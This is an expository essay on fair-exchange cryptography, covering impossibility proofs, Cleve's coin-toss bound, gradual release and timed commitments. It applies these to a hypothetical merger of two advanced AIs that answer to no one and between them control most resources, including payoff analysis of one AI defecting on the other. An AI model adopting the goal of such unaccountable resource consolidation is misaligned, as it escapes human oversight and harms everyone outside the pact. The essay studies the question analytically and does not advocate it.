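# Fair exchange, atomic swaps and the transfer problem in AI mergers

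## What a fair exchange is and what merging AIs would have to exchange

Fair exchange is a problem in cryptography and distributed computing. Two parties who do not trust each other want to swap things of value, and they need a procedure that either gives each of them what the other promised or gives neither of them anything. Typical cases come from online commerce, such as exchanging a payment for software, one signature on a contract for the other, or a message for a receipt. The problem is hard because one party has to deliver first and then depends on the other to deliver in return.

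Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after". His remedy was a power over both parties with enough force to make the second one perform. Without such a power, he thought, any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement. Cryptographers later gave the problem an exact form, and Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two distrustful parties cannot solve it by exchanging messages alone. The same problem applies to a proposal in which two advanced AIs with different goals stop competing and merge into one, because each must finish by handing over everything it owns.

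Two parties on a computer network cannot make an exchange fair by delivering their items at the same instant, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner (2003) explain in *Fair Exchange*, a survey of the field. A digital item consists of many bits and takes time to travel, so the connection can fail partway, or one side can cut it on purpose when it has received enough.

### The three requirements

Pagnia and colleagues start with two parties, A and B. Each holds an item and a description of the item it wants in return, and a checking function returns "true" only if an item matches its description. The parties follow a protocol, which is a fixed list of steps for each of them, and for each party the protocol ends in one of two states, success or abort. The abort state means that the exchange has ended without success, and a party that has kept to every step can end there too, for instance because its partner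 sent the wrong item. As a verb, to abort is to leave an exchange before it has succeeded, whether the protocol provides for that or the party simply stops following it. A protocol solves fair exchange if it meets three requirements:

1. Effectiveness: if both parties follow the protocol, neither wants to abandon the exchange and both items match their descriptions, then A ends with B's item, B ends with A's, and both reach the success state.
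2. Termination: a party that follows the protocol eventually reaches either success or abort.
3. Fairness: if a party breaks the protocol, or an item does not match its description, no honest party wins or loses anything valuable.

Without effectiveness, the problem would be trivial, because a protocol in which both parties abort immediately always terminates and leaves nobody cheated. Termination guards against a different failure, in which A has sent something and then waits, perhaps forever, for a message from B that will settle how the exchange ended.

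"Fair" has a narrow meaning here and does not depend on whether the price is just. A party who agrees to a terrible bargain and receives exactly that bargain has taken part in a fair exchange. The phrase "anything valuable" needs more care, since half of a secret can be worth a lot. *Gracefully Degrading Fair Exchange with Security Modules* (Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues, 2005) therefore defines fairness by information: if an honest party learns nothing useful about the item it expected, nobody may learn anything useful about anyone else's item.

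### Strong and weak fairness

The requirement above is strong fairness, and it must hold by the time the exchange ends. *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (Asokan, 1998) also gives a weaker standard, weak fairness, for cases where strong fairness can't be achieved. Under weak fairness, the honest party may not receive the item, but it gets evidence that it behaved correctly, which it can take to an outside arbiter such as a court.

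Pagnia and colleagues extend this pair into a scale of seven grades. In the top three, the exchange system itself puts things right, whether without any further help from the cheat, with the cheat's eventual cooperation, or by compensating the victim. The next three repeat this pattern through a legal dispute outside the system, and the bottom grade is no fairness at all. Seizure by a bailiff and payment by a debtor who has lost in court fall into different grades, because only the second needs the debtor's cooperation. Compensation ranks below delivery in each group because the victim gets something other than the item they wanted.

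Weak fairness is only as useful as the arbiter who enforces it. Pagnia and colleagues had doubts about relying on one even for human traders, because a lawsuit is expensive and its outcome uncertain, and in most countries it was unclear what sort of digital proof a court would accept. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for commerce among AI agents on blockchains, goes further, claiming that such agents cannot be sued or compelled to testify, and face no meaningful consequence for breach of contract beyond termination. This is overstated for today's agents, because a court can often reach the company that runs the agent. It fits much better the case of two AIs that answer to nobody and between them control most of what there is to control. If one cheated the other, the victim could prove that it had behaved correctly, but no arbiter could make the cheater compensate it.

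### Third parties and time limits

A trusted third party is any person, process or device that both parties rely on to follow the agreed rules. In the simplest arrangement, A and B each send their item to the third party, which checks both items against their descriptions and forwards them only if both match. Pagnia and colleagues require such a party to be trustworthy and available. To be trustworthy, it must run a protocol that A and B know, so that they can rule out that it conspires with one of them. To be available, it must eventually answer every request.

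*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) also requires that the third party have no interest except completing the exchange, and enough leverage over A and B to force it through. How much leverage it needs depends on when it gets involved. A third party that already holds both items only has to release them. In optimistic exchange, A and B deal directly and call the third party only when something goes wrong, so it must be able to produce the missing item itself or make the cheater hand it over.

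The third party also does not have to be a person or a firm. Avoine and colleagues divide the role among tamper-proof chips, one inside each party's computer, which trust one another although their owners do not. For assets that exist on a blockchain, *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) notes that the blockchain can serve as the arbiter. A blockchain is one kind of ledger, a shared record of who owns what that no party can alter alone.

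Fair exchange also depends on what the parties know about message delays. In a synchronous network, there is a known upper limit on how long a message can take. The stricter definition that Avoine and colleagues use also limits how far the parties' computers can differ in speed. In an asynchronous network, messages arrive eventually, but there is no limit on how long they can take. A party waiting for an answer therefore cannot tell whether its partner is slow or has quit, and can only guess how long to wait.

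*Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) points out that an exchange between two honest parties can fail if the deadline is too short, while a long deadline keeps them waiting. The paper also describes how an attacker can exploit a deadline. Alice locks up a payment on a ledger, and Bob can claim it by publishing a signature that Alice wants, provided the ledger confirms his claim in time. Bob broadcasts the signature, but an attacker chokes his network connection until the deadline has passed. Alice now has the signature and can take her money back, though Bob can prove that he delivered. The exchange is therefore only weakly fair, whereas it would have been strongly fair with reliable message times.

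### What a merger would have to move

In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, Dai (2008) described two AIs merging by creating a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by an AI's goals. The two originals then transfer "all information and physical assets" to the new AI, here called the joint machine. The transfer comes last because building the joint machine does not give it control of any resources. Until the transfer, the two originals can still do as they please.

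Dai's case for merging is that each AI can inspect the new machine while it is being built, which he thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He may well be right, but neither AI can learn from inspecting the machine how the other will behave when it is time to transfer its resources. Dai also considered a related case, in which minds that cannot merge instead rewrite themselves to share one goal. He suggested that such a pact might need a trusted third party to verify and enforce it, and asked who could do so once only two groups were left. Two AIs about to transfer their resources to a new machine face much the same question.

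The phrase "all information and physical assets" covers three kinds of item, which behave very differently when an exchange goes wrong.

Some of what merging AIs would have to exchange is secret, such as decryption keys, passwords, designs, plans and the AIs' own code. Secrets are very easy to copy, and Pagnia and colleagues observe that the provider of a digital good has no effective way to make the recipient return it without keeping a private copy. So nobody can undo a half-finished swap of secrets, but a third party can sometimes complete it. Pagnia and colleagues call an item generatable if the third party can produce it when the sender fails to, for instance because the sender deposited a copy beforehand or gave the recipient an encrypted copy that only the third party can open. Copying also complicates a merger because the old AIs are supposed to disappear, yet an AI that hands over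 a secret still has it.

Assets recorded on a ledger, such as coins in a cryptocurrency, have one owner at a time. In Bitcoin, as Liu and colleagues describe it, every participant can see all transactions and their order, and a payer cannot spend the same coin twice as long as the majority of the network is honest. The recipient may have to wait up to an hour before treating a payment as final. Because ownership depends on the record, a rule on the ledger can lock an asset during an exchange and then either release it to the recipient or return it to the giver. This comes close to what Pagnia and colleagues call revocability, the power of a third party to undo a delivery. They add that the giver must never have this power, because it could then wait for the other item to arrive and take back its own.

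The AIs would also have to exchange physical resources that only one party can hold, such as data centres, power stations, mines and factories. Hobbes separated the transfer of a right to a thing from the delivery of the thing itself, and with physical resources the first can happen without the second. A ledger can list the joint machine as the owner of a power station while the old owner still runs the plant and controls the gate. Among people, courts and police enforce delivery. Neither of the technical remedies helps much here. A third party cannot generate a second power station from an encrypted file, and it can revoke a delivery only if it is strong enough to seize the plant. It could pay compensation only if it had reserves on the scale of what the AIs own.

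All three kinds of item also need checking, which Pagnia and colleagues consider an often neglected part of the problem. A buyer can check a standard software package by computing a short digital fingerprint of it and comparing that with a published value, but can't check a promise of "high performance" this way. A merger requires checking that an AI has handed over everything, which is harder still because the AI could deliver every item on an agreed inventory and hold back whatever the inventory leaves out.

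### A running example

Suppose two AIs, A and B, each hold resources worth 100 to themselves. They have built a joint machine, both are satisfied with its code, and a completed merger would be worth 120 to each. If one hands over its resources and the other keeps everything, the first has 0 and the second has 180. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

| | B hands over | B keeps everything |
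|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 120, 120 | 0, 180 |
| A keeps everything | 180, 0 | 100, 100 |

The 180 is the defector's own 100 plus 80 from using what the other AI gave up. The total is below 200 on the assumption that resources built for one AI's purposes suit another's slightly less well. It also reflects the worst case for the joint machine, in which it has no instructions for a failed handover and the defector ends up with whatever the machine has received.

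If A delivers first, B can complete the merger and have 120, or keep everything and have 180, so B gains 60 by defecting. A has the same incentive if B delivers first. Whoever moves last gains 60 by defecting, however many steps come before. A can work this out in advance, so it expects to have 0 if it delivers and 100 if it does not. It keeps its resources, B does the same, and each forgoes the 20 that the merger would have added.

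Going first can make sense for A, but only if it has a lot of trust in B. If A believes that B will deliver with probability *p*, going first is worth 120*p* to A, which is more than the 100 it gets if both keep only when *p* is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. Exchanging simultaneously would not solve the problem as long as each AI remains free to choose, because A does better by keeping whether B hands over (180 against 120) or keeps (100 against 0). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

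Pagnia and colleagues report Buttyán's definition, under which a protocol is fair if a party that departs from it can gain only when the honest party also gains. Each AI starts with 100. A completed merger gives each a gain of 20, but if B defects, B gains 80 and A loses 100, so the exchange is unfair by this definition. A strongly fair exchange would rule out the two cells that contain a 0. Each AI would then hand over its resources, because 120 is more than 100. A weakly fair exchange would leave those cells in place but give the loser proof of the defection. A penalty of more than 60 for the defector would also remove the incentive to defect, provided that someone could collect it from an AI that now held all the resources.

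## Proofs that two parties cannot exchange fairly on their own, 1980 to 2010

In the running example, whichever AI moves last gains 60 by defecting. Even and Yacobi proved a similar result for digital signatures in 1980, without assigning payoffs to the parties. Later proofs made the result more precise and extended it to protocols that use random choices and to networks with unpredictable delays.

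### The last message

Even and Yacobi studied contract signing, in which Alice and Bob each want the other's signature on a contract and a judge steps in only if there is a dispute. They required a property they called agreement, meaning that whenever one party can compute the mutually signed contract, the other can too. *Fair Exchange*, a survey by Torabi Dashti and Mauw (2010), quotes the proof that no two-party protocol achieves this. Suppose Alice can first compute the signed contract after message number *n*. Bob must have sent that message, because Alice needed to receive it. Bob learns nothing from his own message, so he must have first been able to compute the contract after a different message, earlier or later. Between those two messages, one of them can compute the signed contract and the other cannot.

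Michael Rabin independently reached the same conclusion in 1981 for two people who want to swap secrets. Alice and Bob take turns sending pieces of information. At some point one of them, say Bob, can work out Alice's secret while she cannot work out his. Bob then withholds his next message, so he has her secret and she doesn't get his.

The argument needs very few assumptions. Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out that it holds even when every message arrives within a known time, because the problem is a message that Bob never sends. It does assume that neither party already knows the other is honest.

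It also assumes that the parties must be able to finish. Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a property sale in which the seller signs a letter stating that if the buyer signs it too, he will own the property and promises to pay. The buyer's signature binds both parties at the same instant, so the sale is fair. But the buyer can sign whenever he likes. Until he does, the seller cannot sell to anyone else and does not know when the property will stop being hers. Torabi Dashti and Mauw rule this out with a termination requirement, which they call timeliness. The letter also depends on an authority, such as a city hall, that will act on it.

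A more serious gap is that the argument does not show how much Bob can gain from being ahead. To stop at the right moment, Bob has to know that he is ahead. A protocol could use random choices to hide which message is decisive, so that a cheat who guesses usually stops too early and gets nothing. If the protocol hid the decisive message perfectly, one party would still be first but could not take advantage of it. Ruling out such a protocol took a different kind of proof.

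### Cleve's theorem on coin tosses

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two parties who want to toss a coin by exchanging messages. Each has a private source of random numbers and outputs a bit, 0 or 1, at the end. If both are honest, their bits should agree and each value should come up half the time. If one party cheats, it can output whatever it likes, so agreement can't be guaranteed, but the honest party's bit should still be random. The bias of a bit is how far its probability of being 0 is from one half.

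A simple protocol shows the difficulty. B chooses a random bit and sends it in a locked form that it cannot change later. A replies with an unlocked random bit. B then unlocks its bit, and the result is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. B knows the result before A does, so if B wants a 0 and the result is going to be 1, it can quit. If A then tosses a coin by itself, B gets its 0 half the time from the protocol and another quarter of the time from A's coin, so A's bit is 0 with probability 3/4 and has a bias of 1/4. A could instead count quitting as a 1, but then B could get a 1 every time by quitting whenever the result was going to be 0.

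Longer protocols can do better than this, but Cleve's theorem limits how much. Suppose a protocol lasts *r* rounds, with A and then B sending a message in each round, and the bits of two honest parties agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Then at least one of 4*r* + 1 simple quitting strategies biases the honest party's bit by at least ε/(4*r* + 1).

**Default outputs.** An honest party has to output something even if its partner quits, which for Cleve means sending nothing but zeros from some round onwards. So at every stage each party has a default output, the bit it would settle on if the other quit now. Let aᵢ be A's output if B quits at round *i*, and let aᵣ₊₁ be A's output if B never quits. Let b₀ be B's output if A quits at the very start, bᵢ its output if A quits just after sending its message in round *i*, and bᵣ its output if A never quits. These bits form a chain:

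b₀, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …, aᵣ, bᵣ, aᵣ₊₁

Both b₀ and a₁ come from private random numbers before any message has passed, so they are independent. The last two bits are the real outputs of an honest run, and they agree with probability at least 1/2 + ε. Neighbouring bits must therefore start agreeing more often somewhere along the chain, and a cheat can get an advantage at that point.

Suppose A wants B to output 0. One quitting strategy is to follow the protocol honestly up to round *i* and compute A's own default aᵢ before sending that round's message. If aᵢ is 0, A sends the message and then quits, which leaves B with bᵢ. If aᵢ is 1, A quits without sending it, which leaves B with bᵢ₋₁. A is using its own default to predict where the protocol is heading.

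B can do the same with bᵢ. If bᵢ is the value B wants, B sends its message for round *i* and then quits, leaving A with aᵢ₊₁. Otherwise B quits before sending the message, leaving A with aᵢ. Either party can aim for 0 or for 1, which makes four strategies for each round and 4*r* in total. In the one remaining strategy, A quits at the very start, so that B outputs b₀. This exploits a protocol in which B's first default is already biased towards one value.

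**The averaging step.** Write P for probability, and count each bias towards the value that the cheat wants. The biases from A's two strategies for round *i* add up to

P(aᵢ = bᵢ) + P(aᵢ ≠ bᵢ₋₁) − 1

and those from B's two strategies for the same round add up to

P(bᵢ = aᵢ₊₁) + P(bᵢ ≠ aᵢ) − 1.

The bits aᵢ and bᵢ are either equal or different, so those two probabilities sum to 1. Adding the two lines therefore leaves

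P(aᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ) − P(aᵢ = bᵢ₋₁),

which is the amount by which agreement rose during round *i*. When Cleve adds up all the rounds, the terms in the middle cancel, and the total is P(aᵣ₊₁ = bᵣ) − P(a₁ = b₀).

The first of these two probabilities is at least 1/2 + ε. The second is at most 1/2 + *d*, the probability that b₀ takes its more common value, because a₁ is independent of b₀. The total for the 4*r* strategies is therefore at least ε − *d*. A achieves a bias of *d* by quitting at the start, so adding that strategy brings the total to at least ε. The average over all 4*r* + 1 strategies is then at least ε/(4*r* + 1), so at least one of them achieves a bias at least that large.

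If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2. With 10 rounds, the bound is 0.5/41, or about 0.012, so at least one party can cheat to raise the chance of the result it wants from 50 per cent to at least 51.2 per cent. With 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.5/4,001, or about 0.0001. More rounds shrink the guaranteed advantage but never remove it, and some protocols come close to the bound.

The averaging does not identify which strategy works, but a cheat who knows the protocol can run both sides of it many times on its own computer and measure which strategy does best.

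The theorem also covers much more than the last-message argument does, since it allows random choices and requires the parties' bits to agree only slightly more often than chance. A cheating party follows the protocol until it quits and needs about as much computing power as an honest one, so stronger encryption does not help. A party that quits keeps sending zeros, so its partner never has to guess whether a message is late. The proof does assume that the number of rounds has a limit fixed in advance and that the parties share no secret randomness when they start. If a dealer had given both of them the same random bit beforehand, b₀ and a₁ could agree perfectly and the proof would fail, but the dealer would then be a trusted third party.

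### From a fair coin to a fair exchange

Cleve's theorem about coins also applies to exchange, because a perfectly fair swap of random bits would produce a perfectly fair coin. Suppose A and B had a protocol for such a swap. A chooses a random bit *x*, B chooses a random bit *y*, and they exchange them. If the exchange succeeds, each outputs 0 when *x* and *y* are equal and 1 when they differ. If it aborts, an honest party outputs a new random bit of its own.

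Two honest parties always agree under this procedure, so ε is 1/2. In a perfectly fair exchange, A learns *y* only if B learns *x*, so a cheating A must choose *x* or abort while it still knows nothing about *y*. If A completes the swap, B's output depends on whether *y* equals *x*, and each result has probability one half because *y* is random and A chose *x* without knowing it. If A aborts, B tosses its own coin. B's output is therefore unbiased even when A cheats, and the same is true of A's output when B cheats. But by Cleve's theorem, some strategy produces a bias of at least 0.5/(4*r* + 1), so no protocol with a fixed number of rounds can be a perfectly fair exchange.

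The same reasoning sets a minimum on the unfairness of any exchange. Suppose an exchange of *r* rounds behaves like a perfect one except with probability *q*. The coin built from it can then have a bias of at most *q*, so *q* must be at least 0.5/(4*r* + 1). Under the best attack, an exchange of 10 rounds fails to be perfectly fair at least 1.2 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 rounds at least 0.01 per cent of the time. A careless design can be far worse, as the telephone example shows.

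This limit applies to any two AIs that swap secrets by messages alone, however intelligent they are, because a party can cheat just by following the protocol and then stopping early. The limit concerns how often an exchange can go wrong, not how much the victim loses. Cleve's theorem also covers only information, so it does not directly apply to transferring control of a power station, although there too one party has to give up control first.

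### Pagnia and Gärtner on slow networks

The proofs so far depend on one party cheating, but two honest parties can also fail if their network loses messages. Torabi Dashti and Mauw illustrate this with a classic problem from work by Gray in 1978. Two generals will win if they attack a hill together, but either one would be annihilated attacking alone. They can communicate only through runners, who sometimes get lost. A general who sends the plan does not know that it arrived, the one who confirms it does not know that the confirmation arrived, and no number of further messages can remove the doubt. The generals therefore cannot be sure of agreeing on a time to attack. A fair exchange protocol would let them agree, so fair exchange is also impossible if messages can disappear.

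Reliable messengers would solve the generals' problem but would not make contract signing fair. A contributor to the cryptography mailing list thread *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol* makes this point in reply to someone who claimed to have a fair two-party protocol.

Pagnia and Gärtner's 1999 technical report, *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party*, dealt with a case between these two. In their setting, messages are never lost but can be delayed without limit, and a party may crash but never cheats. According to Stanford's course slides *Contract Signing Protocols*, their proof relates strong fair exchange to the consensus problem and adapts an impossibility result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson.

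In the consensus problem, several computers each start with a value, 0 or 1, and must settle on one. No two may decide differently, every computer that keeps running must eventually decide, and both 0 and 1 must be possible results, which rules out always deciding 0. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in the 1980s that no deterministic protocol can guarantee this in an asynchronous network if even one computer may stop. Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a set of lecture notes, calls the result shocking because a computer that simply stops sending messages is such a mild failure.

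In any asynchronous exchange, a computer cannot distinguish a crashed partner from a slow one. If it stops waiting and decides, the partner may still be running and may have decided the other way.

A fair exchange protocol would solve this problem for two computers, A and B. Each computer offers its starting value in the exchange. If the exchange succeeds, both have both values and decide on A's. If it aborts, both decide on 0. Strong fairness ensures that one computer never receives the other's value while the other receives nothing, so they cannot decide differently. Termination ensures that each of them decides, and effectiveness ensures that they can decide on 1 if both start with 1. This would be a deterministic consensus protocol of the kind that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had ruled out, so no such exchange protocol exists.

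This result and the last-message argument concern different problems, and Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that neither implies the other. Pagnia and Gärtner's proof does not assume that either party is malicious, but it no longer applies once there is a known limit on delays. The cheat in Rabin's argument can withhold his message even on a network with perfect timing. Two AIs with fast, dependable connections could therefore disregard the 1999 result, but Cleve's would still apply to them.

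Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008), in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus*, showed that neither problem is generally harder than the other in asynchronous systems where computers may crash. Many researchers had assumed from the link between the two that fair exchange was generally harder. The paper's proof uses failure detectors, which give each computer hints about which others have crashed. Some kinds of detector make fair exchange possible but not consensus, and others do the reverse. The result does not make fair exchange possible in a system without failure detectors.

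*Two Party Fair Exchange*, a 2023 preprint, claims to achieve a form of strong fairness without a third party, on the grounds that Pagnia and Gärtner's 1999 impossibility proof holds only for deterministic protocols with perfect security. This objection applies to the 1999 proof but not to Cleve's, which already allows for random choices and limited computing power. The preprint's protocol also achieves less than perfect fairness. It accepts a fixed chance of failure and assumes that one party's computing power is publicly known to within a factor of about ten.

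### Garbinato and Rickebusch on synchronous networks

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010), in *Impossibility results on fair exchange*, examined synchronous networks in which participants may misbehave in any way, which computer scientists call Byzantine failure. They proved that fair exchange is impossible in these networks unless there is an identified process that every other process can trust in advance. It is not enough for some participant to be honest if the others do not know which one it is.

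The result is older than the date suggests, since Garbinato and Rickebusch already cite it from a companion paper in *A Topological Condition for Solving Fair Exchange in Byzantine Environments* (2006). They then ask how much trust is enough. They split the role of trusted third party among trustees, one for each participant. In practice, the trustees might be tamper-proof chips. Fair exchange then has a deterministic solution if and only if every honest participant can reach more than half of the trustees along paths that contain no Byzantine process. They call this the reachable majority condition.

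A majority is required because the trustees must all make the same decision about whether to release the items. If a trustee that is cut off from the majority is not allowed to decide, its owner never finishes the exchange. If it decides alone, trustees elsewhere may decide the opposite, and some participants will receive their items while others do not.

The condition is strict for two parties, because more than half of two trustees means both. Suppose that A and B each have a trusted chip, but A's chip can reach B's only through B's computer. If B cheats by cutting the connection, A reaches only one of the two trustees, and no deterministic protocol is fair. The condition would hold if the chips were connected by a line that neither owner could cut. It would also hold with a single trusted third party connected directly to both A and B. In a larger exchange, such a party would satisfy the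 condition even if all but one of the participants cheated.

Avoine and colleagues studied chips that can communicate only through their owners' computers. Their protocol is always fair if a majority of the parties are honest. Without an honest majority, the chance of an unfair outcome is inversely proportional to the average number of rounds, so it can be very small but never zero.

A Byzantine party may also harm others even when doing so harms itself. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* uses game theory to study the separate question of whether exchange is possible between agents who cheat only when they gain from it.

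### Exchanges with an honest majority

A large enough group can exchange fairly without any single trusted party if enough of its members are honest. According to Torabi Dashti and Mauw, two groups of researchers showed independently in 1988 that *n* parties with synchronous connections between every pair can compute together securely, and so exchange fairly, if fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. In 1989 Tal Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit to just under half, with a negligible chance of error, for parties that also have a broadcast channel, which prevents a cheat from telling different participants different things by delivering the same message to everyone. Cleve reports that earlier protocols could already toss a coin with negligible bias if fewer than half of the parties were faulty and suitable encryption was available.

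This seems to conflict with Garbinato and Rickebusch's claim that someone must be identified and trusted in advance, probably because their model allows any number of participants to cheat, whereas the protocols from the 1980s rely on a known limit. Knowing that most participants are honest is also a form of trust in advance, though not in anyone in particular. The disagreement disappears with only two parties, because a single cheat leaves no honest majority.

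Secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces, shows why an honest majority matters. Suppose three parties take part and at most one of them cheats. Each splits its item into three pieces, so that any two pieces reveal the item and one alone reveals nothing. Each party gets one piece of every item. Once everyone has checked that the pieces are in place, they all open them together. A cheat who quits at this point gains no advantage, because the two honest parties hold enough pieces to recover every item.

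Two parties have no suitable way to divide the pieces. If one piece is enough to reveal the item, the recipient has the item as soon as that piece arrives. If both pieces are needed, either party can block the other by refusing to open its own.

An AI cannot avoid this limit by running many copies of itself. Cleve extended his theorem to any number of processors by dividing them into halves and treating each half as a single party. With *s* processors and *c* communication channels between them, one half can bias the bit of some processor in the other half by at least ε/(4*rsc* + 1). All the copies that answer to A therefore count as one party, as do all those that answer to B. A third party, C, helps only if it would not side with either of them. C would not have to see any of the secrets, but A and B would each have to trust it not to join forces with the other.

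### What two parties can compute fairly

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness. For two decades, many cryptographers had taken Cleve's theorem to rule this out. In one example, A and B each hold a whole number from a limited range, and both want to know whether A's is larger without revealing their numbers.

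In outline, a preliminary computation gives each party a row of sealed slots, one for every number in the range, which it can open only with the other's help. The slot that matches a party's own number contains the answer, and the rest are empty. The parties then open the slots in ascending order. Suppose A's number is 3 and B's is 7. A reads the answer at slot 3 and quits, hoping to leave B with nothing. B has not reached slot 7, but if A has already seen the answer, A's number can be at most 3, so B can correctly conclude that A's number is not larger.

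If A's number is 9 and it quits at slot 3, B reaches the same conclusion, this time wrongly. But A has learned nothing, and it could have produced the same result by entering a low number, so quitting gives it no new power. The number of rounds grows with the range, so the method suits only small ranges.

Two parties can compare values fairly because a party left waiting can infer the answer from how far the process had got. But in a swap of secrets, A cannot infer B's decryption key from when B stopped. A perfectly fair swap is impossible because it would let the parties exchange random bits and check whether they match, which would be the fair coin toss that Cleve ruled out. Two AIs could therefore fairly learn which of them scored higher on an agreed scale of resources, but they could not swap the keys to those resources with perfect fairness by messages alone.

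## Releasing secrets a little at a time, 1981 to 2023

By Cleve's theorem, two parties who only exchange messages cannot remove every advantage from cheating, but they can try to keep it small. In gradual release, A and B swap long secrets one bit at a time, so neither is ever more than one bit ahead, and a party that quits has nearly as much work left to do as its victim. Other cryptographers have tried to hide which message is decisive, so that a cheater rarely quits at the right moment.

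### Alternating bits

If A and B just took turns, B could send random bits, and A would find out only after giving away its whole secret. The parties therefore have to commit to their secrets in advance and check the bits as they arrive.

Blum (1983), in *How to Exchange (Secret) Keys*, published one of the first methods, which he had circulated as a memo a year earlier. It relied on assumptions from number theory, and one of them soon turned out to be false, according to Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*. Their own protocol for signing a contract works with more general kinds of encryption. It has three steps:

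1. A makes *n* pairs of random keys and encrypts a standard message under each key. It sends B the results, with a signed statement that A is bound by the contract if B can present both keys of any one pair. B does the same for A.
2. For each pair, A sends both keys by oblivious transfer, a procedure in which the recipient gets one of two messages at random and the sender does not learn which. B does the same. Each party now holds one key from every pair, which is not yet a signature.
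3. A sends the first bit of all its keys, B sends the first bit of all its keys, and they go on to the second bit, the third and so on.

The oblivious transfer deters the parties from sending false bits in the last step. If A sends false bits for one key of a pair, there is an even chance that B already holds that key and notices. To stop B from completing any pair, A has to spoil all of them, and the probability of escaping detection is then at most 1 in 2ⁿ. With 20 pairs, that is about one in a million. If A spoils fewer than half of the pairs, B can try pairs at random until one works, and Even and colleagues calculate that B will need on average at most 16 times as long as A. A party can also cheat by sending only true bits but quitting early. A sends each bit first, so the worst case is that B quits before answering. A is then one bit behind and needs about twice as long as B, because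 each missing bit doubles the search.

Brickell, Chaum and colleagues later designed protocols for releasing another common kind of key, the discrete logarithm, so that anyone can check each bit as it arrives (*Gradual and Verifiable Release of a Secret*).

None of this contradicts Even and Yacobi's 1980 result, because Even and colleagues dropped the requirement that both parties become able to compute the signature at exactly the same point. They required only that at every stage, with very high probability, the two parties have about the same amount of work left to finish.

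### An example with two 128-bit keys

Suppose A and B have sent each other encrypted files and now exchange the 128-bit keys to those files a little at a time. The best attack on a partly known key is to try every possibility for the missing bits. At the start there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many for any computer to try. When 60 bits are missing, 2⁶⁰ remain, about a billion billion.

If A can test 2⁶⁰ keys a day and B only 2⁴⁰, A can quit at this point and find B's key within a day, but B would need up to 2²⁰ days, or about 2,900 years, to find A's. The table gives the longest time each would need at different stages.

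| Bits missing from each key | A (2⁶⁰ keys a day) | B (2⁴⁰ keys a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,900 years | 3 billion years |
| 60 | 1 day | 2,900 years |
| 50 | 84 seconds | 2.8 years |
| 40 | less than a tenth of a second | 1 day |

B is exposed for the 20 rounds in which the number of missing bits falls from 60 to 40. Every doubling of A's advantage in computing power adds another round.

The parties could correct for this if they knew the ratio. A would start by giving B 20 extra bits, so that when A lacked 60 bits, B would lack 40, and each would be a day from finishing. But A would have a reason to understate its computing power, so that it could give fewer extra bits, and B might have no way to check. Even and colleagues assumed that the two parties had about equal computing power. They also assumed that both knew the best method of attack, because a secret shortcut would help A as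 much as extra machines. Neither assumption looks safe for two rival AIs.

### Puzzles that extra machines do not help to solve

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. Relying on the time it takes to search for a key was a problem, because a thousand computers can divide up the search and finish it about a thousand times sooner than one. They used repeated squaring instead. The solver squares a number, divides by a large number *N* and keeps the remainder, then squares that remainder and continues in the same way. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the sequence can't be divided among computers.

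The puzzle's setter has a shortcut, because *N* is the product of two primes that only the setter knows. Suppose *N* is 77 and the puzzle asks for ten squarings of 2. A solver has to compute 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16 in turn. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, and someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can subtract multiples of 6 × 10 = 60 from the exponent, which leaves 2⁴, or 16. In a real puzzle, *N* has hundreds of digits, so nobody else can find its factors, and the number of squarings may be around a trillion.

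In 2000, Boneh and Naor's *Timed Commitments* applied the idea to contract signing. A timed commitment is a locked value that the sender cannot change and that the recipient can force open alone after a known number of squarings. The recipient has to be sure in advance that forcing it will work, so the sender lists the results after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more squarings, doubling each time, and proves, without revealing the factors of *N*, that each entry follows from the previous one. About 40 entries cover a trillion squarings.

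To sign a contract, Alice multiplies her signature by a series of masking numbers, each of which takes about twice as many squarings to compute as the one before. Bob does the same with his. They then take turns revealing the masks, starting with the hardest to compute. If Bob quits, he has to compute the remaining masks himself, and Alice has to compute one more than he does, which takes her about twice as long as it takes him.

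In the example with the keys, A had an advantage because it could test about a million times as many keys a day as B. Owning a million times as many machines of the same kind would gain A almost nothing here, because one machine would do the squaring while the rest sat idle. A faster machine still helps. If A's best processor completes each squaring ten times sooner than B's, A can quit and finish in a day, while B needs about 20 days. Boneh and Naor therefore claim fairness only if the two sides' machines run at about the same speed. This is a much weaker condition than equal computing power, but an AI that had secretly built a special chip for squaring would still have an advantage. Boneh and Naor also assume that the squarings cannot be done in parallel, which nobody has proved.

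They also proved that gradual signing needs many rounds. Forging a signature should take at least 2⁵⁰ times as much work as signing honestly, so the work needed to obtain the other party's signature has to fall by that factor during the exchange. With only 10 messages, at least one must cut the work by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 or more, and whoever receives that message can quit with a 32-fold lead. Limiting the lead to a factor of two takes at least 50 rounds, even if the parties have clocks and set deadlines for replies.

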